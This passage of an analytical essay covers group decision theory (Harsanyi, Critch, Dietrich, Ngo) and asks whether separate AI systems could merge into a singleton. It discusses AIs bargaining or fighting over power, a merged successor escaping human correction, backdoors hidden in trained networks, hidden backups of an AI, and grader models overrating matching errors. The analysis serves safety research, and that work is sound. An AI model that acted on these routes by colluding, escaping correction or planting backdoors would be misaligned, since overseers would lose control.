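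If John's and David's utilities are added with equal weight, sausage gets 8, pepperoni 5, anchovy 4, mushroom 3 and cheese 0. This is the ranking they reached by contract, but the sum also ranks gambles, which the argument for the contract did not cover. The pair is indifferent between an anchovy pizza and a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, because the toss would raise John's expected utility by 1.5 and lower David's by 1.5. If David's utility counted more than twice as much as John's, anchovy would rank above pepperoni. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them.

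### When beliefs differ too

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a simple disagreement for which the theorem fails. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them after seeing its colour. Neither cares about the colour, and each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

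Alice and Bob would both like the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving everything to Alice is worth 30r, giving everything to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting the cake is worth 20. The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and otherwise splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but no value of r lets it give everything to Alice for one colour and everything to Bob for the other.

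Economists had proved more general results of this kind long before. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set of probabilities, separately combine their values into one utility function, and then maximise expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose a plan when another would be a Pareto improvement. They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member, called a dictator. In the cake example, a group that averaged the two beliefs would think red and green equally likely. It would value the bet at 15 for each owner and split the cake, although both owners prefer the bet.

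Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a two-member group runs into trouble even without a rule for combining beliefs and values separately. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a version of the result that takes only a few steps to prove. Suppose that the group has its own probability p(s) for each state of the world s, such as the cake being red, and a utility function u that is the same in every state. As in Harsanyi's theorem, unanimity makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, but each member now calculates with its own probabilities. Leaving out constants, this means that in every state

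p(s)u(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂p₂(s)u₂(x).

In state s, the two members' utilities are therefore weighted in the ratio a₁p₁(s) to a₂p₂(s). If Alice and Bob have equal weights, this ratio is 9 to 1 when the cake is red and 1 to 9 when it is green. But the group's utility function is supposed to be the same in both states, so the ratio can't change. So either the members have the same probabilities, or one of the weights is zero and the other member dictates both the group's beliefs and its values.

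The proof assumes that neither member's utility function is a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. A stricter rule would require the group to follow one member's preference whenever the other is indifferent. Even a dictatorship breaks this rule, because the group is indifferent whenever the dictator is, even if the other member has a preference.

Mongin had extended the result to larger groups in 1995. If for every member there is a choice that only that member cares about, the group must take its probabilities from one member. If no member's probabilities are a combination of the others', the group must take its utilities from one member. When both conditions hold, a single member determines the group's probabilities and utilities. A small group of firms with different businesses and different forecasts could easily meet both conditions.

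### Agreement for incompatible reasons

One response is that a group shouldn't always follow its members when they agree. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) discusses two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each is 85% sure that he would win. The first gives winning a utility of 1 and losing −5, so he expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting. The second also gives winning 1, but he doesn't mind dying, so he gives losing 0 and expects 0.85. Not fighting is worth 0 to both, so they agree to fight. But they agree only because each expects the other to lose. If we average their beliefs and their utilities, each man has an even chance of winning, and the duel is worth −0.75.

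Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity" and thought that a group had no good reason to respect it. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that a group has to follow its members' shared preferences only when the results of the options depend on events to which all members assign the same probabilities. A group can follow this rule without having a dictator, but its utility and probabilities must each be a weighted average of its members'.

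Dietrich objects that agreement about a probability can itself be spurious. For example, everyone in a group might think that Brexit would harm the British economy, but have no shared evidence for this. Some think so because they believe that government advisers predict harm and are right, while others think so because they believe that the advisers deny any harm and are wrong.

This response is more useful to someone designing a fair decision rule than to someone predicting what members of an ecosystem will do. Two AI developers might both turn down a joint project because each expects to beat the other in a race. Telling them that their agreement is spurious might not change either one's mind. If a common agent refused deals that all its members wanted, those members would also have a reason to make the deals without it.

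### Moving the weights

Another way to avoid the paradox is to keep unanimity and let the group's utility function differ from state to state. The robot could then count Alice's utility nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, and the reverse if it is green. Mongin shows that this works, because a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated from that member's own beliefs, always respects unanimity.

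The drawback is that nobody can infer the group's beliefs from its choices any more. One observer could say that the robot thinks red and green equally likely but cares more about Alice when the cake is red. Another could say that it thinks red more likely and attaches proportionately smaller utilities to all outcomes in that case. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Some theorists have tried to identify the beliefs by also asking what an agent would prefer if it held some other specified beliefs. According to Mongin, this brings the impossibility back, at least for states in which the members' utilities differ enough. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) likewise found that if two people's utilities depend on the state but are still identifiable, they can reach such a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

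The AI researcher Andrew Critch came to the problem from a more practical direction. He wanted rivals, such as two countries, to find sharing a powerful AI system more attractive than racing to build separate ones. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks which policies for a shared machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one member, by that member's own beliefs, without being worse for another. With two members, these are the policies that always choose the action a that maximises

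w₁ · P₁ · E₁(u₁ | a) + w₂ · P₂ · E₂(u₂ | a)

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. P₁ is the probability that the first member's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed, given what the machine did. E₁(u₁ | a) is the first member's expected utility from the action, judged by that member's own updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second member.

The machine therefore never has to settle who is right to judge what an action is worth to each member. But it gives more weight to a member whose beliefs have better predicted what the machine observes. Suppose two members start with equal weights, one gives an event a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the event happens. Multiplying each member's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the weights become 9 to 1. A second event with the same probabilities would make them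 81 to 1. If the two members' probabilities were swapped for the second event, the weights would be equal again. A member that gave zero probability to something that happens loses all its influence.

If the robot sees a red cake, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. The robot therefore gives it all to Alice, as she and Bob both wanted when they signed. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

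Over a long period, the rule can greatly concentrate power. Suppose one member gives each event in a series a probability of 0.9, the other gives each 0.6, and nine in every ten happen. If they start with equal weights, the better forecaster has about 10 times the other's weight after ten events and about 92 times after twenty. Members that began as equals could therefore end up with a machine that mainly serves one of them, even though each expected to gain from the agreement.

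### Is a policy with moving weights one agent?

Critch proves that the policy is also the best one for a single agent with a fixed goal, even though the weights change over time. This agent assumes that a weighted coin has already decided which of two worlds it is in. One world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts there, while the other is the same for Bob. The agent can't see how the coin fell, so it maximises expected utility across both worlds, giving each a starting probability equal to its starting weight, here one half.

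When the robot sees a red cake, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Alice's world from 0.5 to 0.9. The changing weights are therefore the beliefs of one maximiser that is unsure which member's world is real. Its utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of a world and a history, never changes. The maximiser has no reason to resist the change in weights, because it is only learning about which world is real.

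Such a machine would pass the test of intervening on a group and seeing whether a one-agent model predicts the response, provided the observer knew the members' beliefs and starting weights. An observer who knew only what the machine had done last year might conclude that it had switched sides. The imaginary agent also holds an odd belief, that the truth about cakes has something to do with whose welfare matters. Neither Alice nor Bob believes this, and they don't need to, since each can support the policy for its own reasons.

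A group whose members disagree about facts can therefore still act as one agent, but their agreement is harder to keep. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather cancel the contract, and Critch and Russell note that their result helps only if members stay willing to honour the contract after the bets are settled. They also assume that members have no further control over the machine, and that members know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same beliefs and update by Bayes' rule can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Lasting disagreement of this kind therefore requires different starting beliefs, which AI systems trained in similar ways might not have.

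### Combining beliefs by multiplication

Dietrich starts from what a rational group should look like instead of from what its members would sign. When all the members learn something, he argues, the group should change its mind as one rational person would, by applying Bayes' rule to its earlier beliefs. Averaging probabilities doesn't achieve this, as the duel shows. Suppose that the first gentleman would win if he is the stronger man, and the second would win if he is stronger or has the better weapon. Their probabilities, and two ways of combining them with equal weights, are as follows:

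| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has the better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Now both men learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its ordinary average, the first man's chance of winning rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the duel is worth about 0.08. But if each man updates and the group averages again, the chance is only 0.72, and the duel is worth −0.19. The group would have planned to fight in this situation, then refused when it arose. Anyone who can predict this kind of reversal can exploit the group.

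With the geometric average, both routes give the first man a chance of about 0.80 and make the duel worth 0.01. To calculate this average, the group raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1 across all states. Bayes' rule removes the states that the evidence excludes and leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. The group's ratio between two states depends only on the members' ratios between them, so the group gets the same result whether it combines the probabilities first or updates them first.

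Dietrich proves that, with three or more states and fixed values, only one family of rules meets his conditions. These rules combine utilities by a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem does, and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. The group must update correctly, its preferences must change smoothly as the members' do, and it must respect unanimous indifference when the members have identical beliefs about everything. This last condition is so weak that the group can refuse the duel both men want, as it does before they learn about the weapon.

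The result also depends on how the group divides up the possibilities. If we merge the two states in which the second gentleman wins, then before the news the first man's chance of winning falls from slightly more than one half to exactly one half. Ordinary averages don't have this problem. If a member with some weight gives a state zero probability, the whole group rules that state out. Under Critch's rule, that member would instead lose its influence if the state occurred.

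Dietrich's group is a single agent in the ordinary sense, with one set of beliefs and one utility function. It may be a good model for a laboratory or a standards body that has to explain its decisions. Separate firms that can each refuse to join seem more likely to insist on something like Critch's bets.

### When every member gains from joining

Harsanyi, Critch and Dietrich all separate what a member believes from what it wants. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two as one. They describe an agent by how likely it is to bring about each outcome, and they define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of that probability. They chose the logarithm because training usually pushes a language model to give a high log-probability to the text in its training data.

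A group in this theory has a geometric average of its members' distributions, and a member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose that two members both strongly favour outcome A but disagree about B and C:

| | A | B | C | First member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Second member | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
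| Geometric average | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

Both members, whose positions mirror each other, do better under the geometric average. It multiplies their probabilities, which favours the outcome they both like and penalises any outcome that one of them strongly dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that under an ordinary average no member can gain unless another loses. This is because an ordinary average is at least as spread out as the members' distributions are on average, and these members lose utility when probability moves towards outcomes they consider unlikely.

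Joint gains are also impossible when there are only two outcomes. If one member gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.9, the group's probability lies between them, so the second member's favourite outcome gets a lower probability than that member gave it. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, some groups can make every member better off, but others can't under any set of weights. A member can also gain while one of its parts loses. For example, joining a consortium might benefit a company but harm one of its divisions.

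The gains in this theory depend on an unusual assumption about how an agent acts alone. The first member gains by joining only because, alone, it would choose B or C a tenth of the time. An ordinary maximiser with the same utilities would always choose A and get −0.11, which is better than anything the group offers. The assumption may describe a language model choosing its next word fairly well, but it fits a firm less well. The theory also represents beliefs and goals by the same numbers, so its numbers don't show whether two members expect different things or want different things, the distinction that caused the problem for Harsanyi's theorem.

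### Coalitions that stay coalitions

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper, has a broader idea he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete. In *Coalitional agency*, he contrasts this idea with the expectation that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until each AI pursues one simple goal. Ngo argues that AIs might resist this process because keeping their existing goals is useful for most purposes.

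Ngo thinks weighted sums are a poor way to combine agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in exact proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to how it's divided, so it can't value a fair split. Critics answer that an indifferent agent could give each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. They say both could then expect more cake than if they shared every cake equally. Ngo replies that this works only under idealised conditions. In practice members would have to tell each other what they value, and each could gain by lying.

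Ngo therefore expects members to bargain over decision procedures instead of a utility function, and to prefer procedures that reward honesty. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither needs to know or trust the other's preferences. Ngo suggests that a larger coalition might use prediction markets to settle its beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to choose values. Market prices would serve as the group's beliefs, and vote results as its goals.

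A prediction market would shift influence much as Critch's rule does. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal amounts of money and each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A ticket that pays 1 if the cake is red will sell for 0.50, and if the cake is red, Alice ends up with nine tenths of the money. Unlike under Critch's rule, both stake their money beforehand, so nobody has to persuade Bob to honour a contract afterwards.

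Critics doubt that such a coalition would last. Critch's theorem implies that a single maximiser could carry out any efficient policy, so a coalition whose members make separate decisions will usually miss some gains. Its members might then replace it with one agent or pick a leader at random. Ngo points out that a random leader is very inefficient. In the cake example, randomly choosing a leader who then took everything would give each member an expected utility of 15, compared with 20 from sharing. A leader who promised to serve everyone would do better, but would have little reason to keep the promise once the others had no power. Couples and democracies often accept some inefficiency to avoid this risk.

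The critics also argue from biology that strong competition might turn the members of a coalition into parts of a system with a single purpose. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms that can't survive alone, yet it drifts and catches prey like a single animal. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ordinary maximisers would behave alike if they planned perfectly, but he thinks AI would be better described as a coalition until well after it surpasses people.

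Neither side has a theorem about which kind of group survives, and Ngo acknowledges that his hypothesis needs much more mathematics. The critics' case is strongest where members can check one another's goals and hold a common agent to its promises, because members then gain little protection from keeping separate powers. Human groups have rarely been able to do either reliably. If AI systems can, they may decide they no longer need to tolerate the inefficiency that keeps coalitions plural.

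## What it takes for separate AI systems to merge

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge. In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) asked how AI systems would make the same choice. Dai concluded that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies.

### Trade or merge

Companies that trade with each other have to negotiate and enforce each deal, and they miss some good deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. A merger removes some of these costs but raises others. The managers and staff of a large company have their own interests, and the owners lose money when employees pursue those interests and also have to pay for supervision. Economists call both of these losses agency costs.

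Dai thought AIs could merge without them. Two AIs would build a third whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they know and own. The third AI would need no supervision, because it would want exactly what its makers had agreed on. They would have to check it only once, while building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

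The reasoning resembles a much older argument about why firms exist. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that people set up firms, even though prices can already coordinate production, because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they can't say far in advance exactly what they will want. An employee instead signs one contract agreeing to follow instructions within certain limits.

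Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. The internal cost rises as the firm grows because managers make more mistakes and put resources to worse uses, especially when the firm's activities are far apart or very different.

These limits have little to do with loyalty, since a manager who wants only what the owners want can still assign the computers to the wrong project. Dai's third AI would escape agency costs but not necessarily these limits, so the argument supports a singleton only if central control remains more efficient than trade at every size. AIs may have an advantage here too, because they might need fewer layers of managers.

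In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai described another route, which doesn't require utility functions that anyone can write down. A company could replace its staff with copies of one AGI, all loyal to the chief executive. Coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, which is one reason companies stop growing, and Dai expected such a workforce to remove almost all the costs that come from differences in values. He saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy, and suggested that a country might nationalise its industry and put it under one AGI to outcompete other countries. One system would then take over the others' business without combining their goals with its own.

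### Agreeing on the shares

Before two AIs can merge, they have to agree on how much their successor will serve each of them. That depends partly on what each could get by force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

Suppose two AIs both want a prize worth 10. The stronger would win a fight with probability 0.9, and each would lose 1 in the fight whatever the outcome. The stronger can expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from fighting, and the weaker can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Any split that gives the stronger between 8 and 10 is better for both than fighting, if they can enforce it. That range is 2 wide because a fight would destroy 2 in total. If they share that saving equally, the stronger gets 9 and the weaker gets 1.

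A side can improve its share by becoming more dangerous, even if it still expects to lose a fight. If the weaker AI could raise the stronger one's losses in a fight from 1 to 3, the stronger would expect only 6 from fighting, and an equal split of what they save by not fighting would give the stronger 8 and the weaker 2. Both sides therefore have a reason to arm before they negotiate.

The shares also don't translate simply into weights. An AI that maximises a weighted sum may give everything to the side with the larger weight, as it would with Alice and Bob's cake. The two systems could instead divide the resources by contract or draw lots, with a 90% chance that the successor serves only the stronger one. If they disagree about facts, they may want the weights to change as events prove one of them right.

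Drawing lots depends heavily on enforcement. If the stronger AI loses the draw, it gets nothing by honoring the result and expects 8 from a fight. Without enforcement it would fight, and the weaker AI would have to win both the draw and the war, which has a 1% chance of happening.

The two may also disagree about who would win. If the stronger puts its chance at 0.9 and the weaker puts its own at 0.4, the first demands at least 8 and the second at least 3, which together exceed the prize. Talking doesn't easily resolve this, because each side gains by seeming strong and may have to keep its real advantages secret. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information about both armies, but telling the Russians how it planned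 to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

AIs might avoid this problem by letting a sealed program examine both sides' secrets and report only the odds. But both would have to trust that program with information the other side could use to defeat them, so they would need to solve much of the problem of building a common successor before they could agree on its goals.

When many agents can merge, how they divide the gains affects how far merging goes. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models agents that join binding agreements step by step. The agents do better if they divide what a merger will bring over the long run instead of what it brings immediately. If merging brings long-run gains, agents following this rule all join one coalition within n − 1 moves, where n is the number of agents. In one version of the model, the agents are competing producers, and a coalition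 of all of them is a cartel that harms their customers.

### Proving goals and handing over resources

Under Dai's plan, an AI has no reason to lie about which goal it has, because one that wants paperclips but claims to want staples will get a successor that makes staples. It can still gain by exaggerating how little it needs the deal. The successor's goals matter more than this exaggeration, because both sides will depend on those goals after giving up everything else.

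They would therefore build the successor somewhere both could watch. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way for rivals to inspect each other without giving away secrets. The paper is about emulations, programs that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains, but the method would work for other copyable software. Each side contributes copies of itself to a joint team. The team works inside a program whose code everyone can read, and it can send out only short, public messages. Its members regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they forget what they have seen. Each member can raise the alarm independently.

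Inspectors can watch a successor being built and still not understand it. They may be able to prove what an ordinary program will do in specified conditions, but if the successor is a trained network, one side might corrupt the training so that the network later favours that side. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no practical test of its answers will reveal. An AI good enough to give convincing evidence of its intentions may also be good enough to fake it. A formal proof is harder to fake, but it applies to a particular piece of code, and the other side still has to make sure that code is what runs.

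The handover can fail even if both AIs trust the successor. Suppose they agree that the stronger one gets 9 out of 10 and the weaker one gets 1, and the weaker one gives up its computers first. It can no longer resist, so the stronger one can keep its own resources and take the whole 10. Fearon describes this problem for territory that is also a source of military power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, seemingly to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared that he would use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed.

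Moving in small steps helps. According to Fearon, this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the odds of victory abruptly. Powell (2006) similarly traces breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. Two AIs could transfer a thousandth of their computers at a time, each waiting for the other, so neither could gain much by stopping. This works less well for things that don't come in small pieces, such as the password to a weapons system.

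An advantage from striking first can make every agreement unstable. Suppose two AIs are competing for a prize worth 10, and fighting would lose each of them 1. The stronger would win with probability 0.95 if it attacked first, but only 0.7 if the weaker did. The stronger would therefore expect 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 from attacking first, and the weaker would expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. These add up to 10.5, which is more than the prize, so under any division of it at least one AI would expect to do better by attacking. The problem might be severe for AIs that could disable each other within seconds.

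Software agents have some easy ways to make promises binding. *Does the grand coalition form?* lists collateral held in escrow, deposits that an agent loses if it leaves the coalition, and agreements that a shared protocol carries out automatically. These work well when only money is at stake, but a deposit won't deter an agent that could win control of everything, including the system that holds the deposit.

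AIs that can't build a joint successor might each modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone did so. Dai noticed that this process could leave two large blocs with no third party to check them. Even a common goal may not be enough. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two systems with the same utility function that could remain stuck on the worse of two options because each expected the other to choose it.

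### Can trained systems merge at all?

Dai acknowledged in 2008 that the argument seems to depend on viewing intelligence as an optimisation process, an assumption he had criticised. The argument also works only if each AI's goals are in a form that can be combined with another's, and the goals of today's trained networks are not in such a form.

Robin Hanson made a similar objection to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that many parts of a large system could share with almost no effort. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a mind. If parts of a system adapt to different tasks, their values may change along with their skills, and the differences could be difficult to find and remove. Brains, families and firms share values more closely than nations do, which he took as evidence that sharing values gets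 harder as systems get larger.

Two AIs might be able to merge without writing their goals down. If each had a component that scored how good an outcome was, they could train a successor on a weighted average of the two scores. AIs with such a component might outcompete those without one, because they could merge. But a powerful successor would search for whatever scored highest, including unfamiliar outcomes that one of the components scored too highly by mistake. Developers already combine models by averaging their parameters, usually models that come from the same base model. This can combine their skills, but it doesn't set how much influence each model has over a shared goal.

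The ability to coordinate is also likely to grow gradually, and at different rates in different systems. People would then see partial mergers, such as joint ventures with a common AI manager, before complete ones, and would have time to respond. This is a good reason to doubt that a singleton would suddenly form from AIs that were independent a week earlier. Gradual growth offers less protection if many potential mergers are almost worthwhile, because by Coase's rule, many of them could become worthwhile at about the same time if checking a successor became slightly easier.

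### Systems that accept human correction

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai considered two implications of merging for people. The first is that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't rely on being protected by the same laws. The second concerns corrigible AIs, which let people shut down or change them and any successors they build.

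Suppose a corrigible AI merges with one that accepts no correction. If people can still correct the successor, they can cancel the second AI's share at any time. If they can't, the corrigible AI has given up the control that its developers built it to preserve. Dai thought such a merger seemed impossible, and saw the same difficulty for two AIs that are corrigible in different ways, for instance because they answer to different governments.

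If merging brings large gains, AIs that nobody can correct could outcompete corrigible ones. Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise, developers would be under pressure to stop making their systems corrigible.

The strength of that pressure depends on how much better merging is than trading. A corrigible AI can still trade, and the people who control it can sign contracts on its behalf, as companies do. Corrigible AIs that answer to the same person hardly need to merge, since that person can already direct them all, as in Dai's company of loyal copies. The inability to merge is also partly a benefit, because an AI that can't agree to end human control over it can't become part of a singleton that nobody controls. It becomes a serious disadvantage only if somebody else has systems that can merge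 and lets them.

### How cells and insects became parts of a whole

Evolution has turned groups of separate organisms into single ones many times. Free-living bacteria became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, single cells became animals and plants, and some insects became parts of colonies. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events major transitions. After such a transition, members that could once reproduce alone can do so only as part of a larger whole.

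West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions. The members must depend on the group to reproduce, and there must be so little conflict among them that the group behaves like one organism maximising its own reproduction. Groups can meet either condition without the other:

| Group | Do members depend on it to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? |
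|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No |

Relatedness explains much of this pattern. William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that evolution favours helping a relative when rB > C, where r measures how likely the two are to share genes by descent, B is the benefit to the relative, and C is the cost to the helper. This explains why animals cooperate, but a major transition also requires the helper's interests to match the group's in nearly every case.

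Some insects can either help their mother raise siblings or have offspring of their own. If the mother mates with one male for life, such an insect is related by 1/2 to both its siblings and its own offspring (leaving aside the unusual inheritance of ants and bees). Whichever option produces more young is then best for both the insect and the colony. If each sibling has a different father, the insect is related to them by only 1/4. Raising three siblings instead of two offspring would then benefit the colony but not the insect, because 3 × 1/4 is less than 2 × 1/2.

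Insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where mothers mated with one male for life. Complex multicellular life evolved only where cells stayed together after dividing, so they were all copies of one original cell. *Multicellularity in animals* compares the two because in both, a relative's offspring are as valuable to a member's genes as its own offspring. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness in these transitions. Slime mould cells gather from different families and can gain a lot by cooperating, but they have never become a permanent organism.

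Groups can also suppress conflict directly. Honeybee workers destroy so many of the eggs laid by other workers that a worker gains little by laying. West and colleagues think suppressing competition played a limited part in most transitions within a species, but they consider policing among ants, bees and wasps an important exception. Workers in these species are more closely related to their own sons than to their brothers, so some conflict remains even in a colony with a single queen that mated with only one male, and policing can then complete the transition. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees that there was no conflict to suppress among the first identical cells, but argues that insect families had some from the beginning. When a queen dies, each daughter benefits more from replacing the queen than from helping a sister do so, because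 her own offspring would carry more of her genes than a sister's would. A conflict of this kind persists in *Melipona* bees, where 5–14% of individuals wastefully develop as queens.

Unrelated partners can also become one organism if they share a fate. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring inside the cell, so they can spread only if the cell reproduces. Bacteria that move easily between hosts, however, can benefit from exploiting one and leaving for another.

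This is the closest parallel to a merger between rival AIs, and it suggests that an AI that has kept a hidden backup of itself can still leave. The comparison is limited because AIs might sign contracts and accept a loss now for a gain later, and neither is possible in evolution. But people can do both, and human societies have remained collections of individuals despite enormous gains from cooperation.

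### Which conditions AI copies would meet

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they are at least as closely related as the cells of a body. But relatedness unites cells because evolution has shaped them to spread the genes they share. Identical parameters give copies the same dispositions, which may not include concern for one another. If each copy wants a reward for its own work, as Salib feared, making the copies more alike won't stop them from competing for rewards. They have very little reason to compete if they all want the same state of the world.

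Copies also diverge as they work, much as cells mutate. Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a short time and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. Animals do something similar by growing each new body from a single cell, so most mutations in the old body aren't passed on. Shulman thought that emulations willing to be deleted this way could form superorganisms, groups whose members sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and that these would outcompete emulations that each wanted to survive. Developers already run most AI models similarly, starting each job from the same parameters and keeping little or nothing of what that copy learned.

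Hanson objected that frequent resets would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks become better at them, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. Keeping the copies alike therefore means limiting what they learn, and competition may favor letting them learn more. Hanson also thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman expected from shared values.

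If copies keep what they learn and can influence how often they are copied, selection could begin within the group. The copies best at getting copied would spread, whatever their original goal, much as cancer cells spread at the expense of the body. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry and colleagues warned in April 2026 that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Maarten Boudry argued in a commentary that they had overstated how near this was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious harm.

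Copies of a model only partly share a fate. A developer may retire them all together, which gives them a common interest if they care about surviving. But one copy can keep running after another stops, copies working for competing clients may have opposite instructions, and someone who steals the parameters can run new copies elsewhere. Judged by West and colleagues' two conditions, copies with a common goal and frequent resets would most resemble the social aphids, which have little conflict among themselves but don't need the group to reproduce.

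## How far systems built on the same models already act alike

Separate AI systems that run on the same model may come to act as one without merging or even exchanging a message. Two rival banks and a tax office might all rent one base model and give it different instructions. Their agents would then share habits, errors and perhaps values that none of the three clients chose. All copies of a model share its dispositions, such as doing a certain kind of work carelessly, and there could be a great many copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continue for another, the world could run about ten billion AI systems for each one it can run today.

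Systems can act alike without acting together. If twenty people set their watches by the same slow clock, they will all, without anyone intending it, miss the same train.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

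Agreement above chance is easy to reach, because question writers include tempting wrong answers that people who err would probably pick too. This may also partly explain why more accurate models agreed more, since the questions they still miss could be the ones with the most plausible wrong answers. Tempting answers don't explain why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more than others. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. The number of brands is therefore a poor measure of how many independent systems there are.

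Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

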